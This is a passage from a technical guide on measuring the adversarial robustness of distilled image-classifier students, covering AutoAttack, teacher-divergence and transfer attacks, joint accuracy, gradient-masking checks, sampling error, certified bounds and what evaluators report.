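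Returning the image with the highest loss solves this for the margin loss, which is positive only for errors, but not for teacher divergence. Suppose the first class is correct and the teacher wrongly outputs (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) on the original image. At a random start, the student outputs (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), which is an error with a clean-teacher divergence of 0.05. The attack then reaches an image on which the student outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), which is correct but has a divergence of 1.14. Code that keeps only the image with the highest loss would return this one and discard the error.

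The attack should therefore keep any misclassified image it finds, as Gowal and colleagues' version of PGD does. This adds almost no computation, since each step already computes the student's output.

### Run AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, with settings that stay the same for every model:

| Component | What it tries to do | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raise label cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps |
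| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Raise one wrong class above the true class | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Find the smallest change that produces the target class | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| Square Attack | Find an error by random search, using only the class scores | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes that score highest on the original image. On CIFAR-10 they cover every wrong class, but on CIFAR-100 they leave out 90 of the 99.

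Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and carries part of each step over into the next. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then returns to the best image found so far. In a 100-step run, the first checkpoint comes after 22 steps and later ones are closer together, so a broad search gradually becomes a local one. An evaluator who uses Auto-PGD with a divergence loss should log errors separately, because Auto-PGD treats the image with the highest loss as the best.

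Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. It found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. The targeted DLR component was the most dependable. It left accuracy at most 12 points higher than the best component did on any network, compared with up to 89 points higher for the cross-entropy component.

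AutoAttack takes much more compute than PGD. For networks with about 51% robust accuracy at 8/255, Scionis and colleagues measured roughly 5,070 passes per image, five times as many as the PGD runs suggested above use for one loss. For networks with no robust accuracy, they measured fewer than 200, presumably because later components run only on images that earlier ones failed to break.

### How far to trust AutoAttack

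Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks, which are designed for one defence, cannot be automated. No single strategy they used would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. They also found that many defenders had simply reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

These positions are compatible because failing AutoAttack is enough to reject a defence, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. For example, Pintor and colleagues describe a defence that replaced the network's activation function with one that makes the loss change abruptly. The two untargeted forms of Auto-PGD left it with 35% and 28% accuracy, but an attack that averaged gradients over many nearby points reduced its accuracy to 9%.

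A distilled student is usually an ordinary network with no randomness, detector or image filter for an adaptive attack to target, so AutoAttack's standard components suit it well. Some evidence also suggests that AutoAttack is close to the limit of known gradient attacks in this setting. Scionis and colleagues selected the best combinations from a large pool of attacks, allowing up to 12,000 passes per image, and tested them on 13 networks they hadn't used for the selection. At the standard per-pixel budgets, AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average than these combinations. However, their pool contained no query-based attacks, and they didn't tune any attack to a particular defence.

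Adapting an attack to a student mostly means using what the evaluator knows about the student's training, including the teacher, the temperature and any unusual soft labels.

### Add the two teacher-divergence losses

Attacks that maximize clean-teacher or same-input divergence can push the student towards the right answer, so they only supplement the earlier attacks, in case they find errors that those miss. Both need a random start because the gradient is zero wherever the student and teacher agree exactly.

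Clean-teacher divergence takes little more computation than cross-entropy. Same-input divergence takes far more because it also runs the teacher at every step. In Goldblum and colleagues' pairing, where the teacher takes 70 times as much computation as the student, a single 100-step run would take the same computation as 14,200 student passes, nearly three times as much as AutoAttack. It makes sense to run this attack only on images on which every other attack has failed.

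A divergence attack has failed if its loss rises steeply while few answers change. This is common and is weak evidence about the student's robustness. The useful number is how many images the attack breaks that no earlier attack broke. If there are more than a handful, the evaluator should find out why the cross-entropy and margin attacks missed them.

### Transfer examples from the teacher

In a transfer attack, the evaluator attacks the teacher with cross-entropy and then tests the student on the resulting images. The attack doesn't use the student's gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses that zero or misleading gradients would hide. Because the teacher is large, 100 steps take as much compute as about 14,000 student passes in the same pairing, but the evaluator can reuse the images for every student of that teacher.

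AutoAttack is a poor source of these images because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, it returns the original image whenever it fails. The student would then be tested on an unperturbed image wherever the attack on the teacher failed. Attacks that minimize the perturbation, such as FAB, are also unsuitable because they stop close to the teacher's decision boundary, and the student's boundary is in a different place. The highest-loss image from PGD is a better choice.

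Transferred examples should fool the model on fewer images than direct attacks do, and if they fool it on more, the direct attacks have failed. Fooling it on fewer is only weak evidence of robustness. Against one defence that compressed images before classifying them, transferred Auto-PGD examples left accuracy at 51% to 70%, while an attack on the full defence left it at 1%.

### Run a query-based attack on its own

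A query-based attack uses only the student's outputs, so faulty gradients can't affect it. AutoAttack already includes Square, but runs it last, so its result there adds little information about gradients. Running Square separately on all the images, with 5,000 forward passes per image, allows a direct comparison with the gradient attacks.

Croce and Hein's results show how useful that comparison is. On seven of their 28 CIFAR-10 networks with per-pixel budgets, Square left lower accuracy than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. For all seven, cross-entropy alone overstated robust accuracy by more than 13 points compared with AutoAttack. On two other networks, cross-entropy overstated it by 22 and 30 points even though Square did not leave lower accuracy. On the remaining 19, cross-entropy overstated it by less than nine points.

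RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, flags an evaluation when accuracy is lower under the Square attack than under the gradient attacks. A flag is a good warning, but the lack of one is little evidence that the evaluation is reliable.

### Count an image as robust only if it survives everything

A model is robust on an image if no permitted change causes an error, so one successful attack disproves robustness even if every other attack fails. A real attacker could also try several methods and use whichever worked. Adding attacks can't cause a robust image to be counted as broken, because anyone can check that the saved adversarial image is within the budget and that the student misclassifies it.

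Suppose a student correctly classifies 840 of 1,000 unaltered test images. The cross-entropy attack breaks 300 of these and the margin attack breaks 320, including 285 that both attacks break.

| Attack | Images broken | Still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 540 | 54.0% |
| Margin loss | 320 | 520 | 52.0% |
| Either | 300 + 320 − 285 = 335 | 505 | 50.5% |

Joint accuracy is lower than accuracy under either loss alone because 15 images are broken only by cross-entropy and 35 only by the margin loss. Even a weak attack can improve the estimate. If a clean-teacher attack broke 120 images, including 4 that neither loss had broken, joint accuracy would drop to 50.1%.

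Evaluators can't calculate the joint figure from the single ones. With 300 and 320 images broken, it could range from 22.0%, if the attacks broke no images in common, to 52.0%, if the margin attack broke every image that cross-entropy did. Evaluators therefore need to record which images each attack broke, as well as how many. In one real case from Croce and Hein, the best single component left 31.19% accuracy and all four together left 29.35%.

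### Investigate anomalies

Some results should stop an evaluator from reporting a figure until there is an explanation:

- A query-based or transferred attack breaks more images than the white-box attacks.
- Accuracy rises when the attack takes more steps.
- Accuracy barely falls, or rises, when the budget grows.
- An attack with no limit on the change still leaves some correct answers.
- A one-step attack does as well as PGD, or better.

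Doubling the budget is a cheap test and seems to be a sensitive one. The results below come from Gomes, probably on about 200 images:

| Network | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | Fall | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues' defence | 59.0% | 33.0% | 26.0 | 57.0% |
| FeaScatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 6.0 | 39.0% |
| Adv-Interp | 73.5% | 70.0% | 3.5 | 39.0% |

For the nine published defences without signs of masking, the fall was 26 to 34 points. FeaScatter and Adv-Interp were among the networks that passed most of the usual checks in Ma and colleagues' study. The query-based attack barely exposed them here either, as its results were within half a point of PGD's.

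The unlimited attack is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues found that it failed on three or four of ten images for Carmon and colleagues' defence and concluded that the published evaluation was unreliable. Gomes's unlimited attack on the same defence reduced its accuracy to zero. The two used different versions of PGD, so a failure may reflect how the attack was set up. Such a failure is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy at 8/255 is wrong.

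Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into six automatic indicators. They recommend checking the first two on a small sample before the main attack.

| Indicator | When it fires | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | Bypass the faulty component when computing gradients; for a saturated softmax, use the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over nearby points |
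| Silent success | The run passes an error but ends on a right answer | Save every error |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | An image fools the stand-in model but not the target | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no budget at all | Change the loss |

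They tested the indicators on 100 images from a network trained with defensive distillation. Accuracy was 99% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the first and last indicators fired. When Auto-PGD used the DLR loss instead, accuracy was 0% and no indicator fired.

The DLR loss can fail too. One defence with a built-in detector produced nearly equal scores for all classes, so the denominator of the DLR loss became extremely small. Auto-PGD reduced the defence's accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy.

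For a distilled student, the first remedies to try are rescaling the logits if gradients are missing and margin decomposition if the gradients may point the wrong way. When a remedy reveals new errors, the evaluator should rerun it on all surviving images and update the joint figure. If no indicator fires, the evaluator has ruled out only the known failures.

### Allow for sampling error

A test set is a sample, so robust accuracy has a standard error of

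√[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the accuracy and n the number of images. Near 50%, this is 0.5 points for 10,000 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 5 for 100. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Many evaluations use subsets to save time. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. That is enough to reveal a masked defence but not to separate two students half a point apart.

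Evaluators should compare students on the same images and look at the images where their outcomes differ. Suppose student A has 52.0% joint accuracy on 10,000 images and student B has 51.3%. If they had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, as large as the gap.

Now suppose both students were tested on the same images, with 450 surviving only on A and 380 only on B. Images with the same outcome for both students don't affect the difference, which has a standard error of about √(450 + 380), or 29 images. That is 0.29 points, so A's lead of 0.7 points is 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. If the two counts had been 1,200 and 1,130, the same lead would be only 1.4 standard errors. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same two counts.

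This covers only the choice of test images. Retraining the same student with a different random seed can change its robustness by more than half a point, so a claim about a method, rather than about one finished student, needs several training runs.

### Add a bound from below where possible

Every attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a program called a verifier proves that the student's answer stays correct under every permitted change.

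Ordinary robust networks are very hard to certify, so researchers train students for the purpose. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, introduced AD-CERT, whose training loss has two parts:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x′) + α · (interval loss).

The first part is adversarial distillation. The second is an interval loss, which bounds the student's logits layer by layer, much as Lamb and colleagues did, and computes cross-entropy from the worst gaps those bounds allow. This loss overstates the true worst case, but reducing it makes the student easier to verify. Its weight α is small because too much interval loss lowers ordinary accuracy, though too little makes the student hard to certify again.

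| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 41.99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% |

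For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, true robust accuracy on the test images lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. A stronger attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.85 points, so the choice of attack loss hardly matters. The tradeoff is lower ordinary accuracy, almost 20 points below the teacher's 73.55%. The student is also far less accurate under attack than the uncertified ResNet-18 students in other papers, many of which keep about 50% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. Nor has distillation produced the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, since SortNet, a specialised architecture, reached 40.39%.

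The teachers' certified accuracy is reported as about 0% because the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that figure, since zero successes would not be surprising even if the verifier could prove robustness for 20% of all images. The result shows how slow verification is for ordinary robust networks, and why most evaluations of distilled students report no lower bound on robust accuracy.

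The two bounds can also rank students differently. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, a student trained to match its teacher's internal features had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 68.38% for AD-CERT, but its certified accuracy was 59.80%, against 65.20%. Each student's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and AutoAttack figures. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which student is more robust.

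### What to report

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) observes that reported robustness depends on the protocol as well as on the strength of the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) adds that results are particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, and they traced five programming errors in published attack code. A name such as "PGD-20" is therefore not a sufficient description. A reader needs the following to repeat the evaluation:

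- **Threat model:** the norm and budget, and whether the attacker has the student's weights, the teacher or both.
- **Student:** how the evaluator chose the checkpoint and on which images, and how many times the student was trained.
- **Each attack:** the loss, number of steps, step size, number of restarts and type of random start, with the name and version of the code.
- **Teacher-based losses:** the order of the arguments in KL, which input the teacher sees, whether gradients pass through the teacher, and the temperature applied to each network.
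- **Stopping rule:** whether the attack saves every error, the highest loss or only the last image.
- **Results:** accuracy without an attack, accuracy under each attack and joint accuracy, with the number of test images and the standard error.
- **Checks:** the share of zero gradients, the result of doubling the budget, and any anomaly that remains unexplained.

Publishing a list of the images each attack broke takes little effort, and it lets other researchers add their own attacks to the joint figure or make a paired comparison with a new student without repeating the evaluation.
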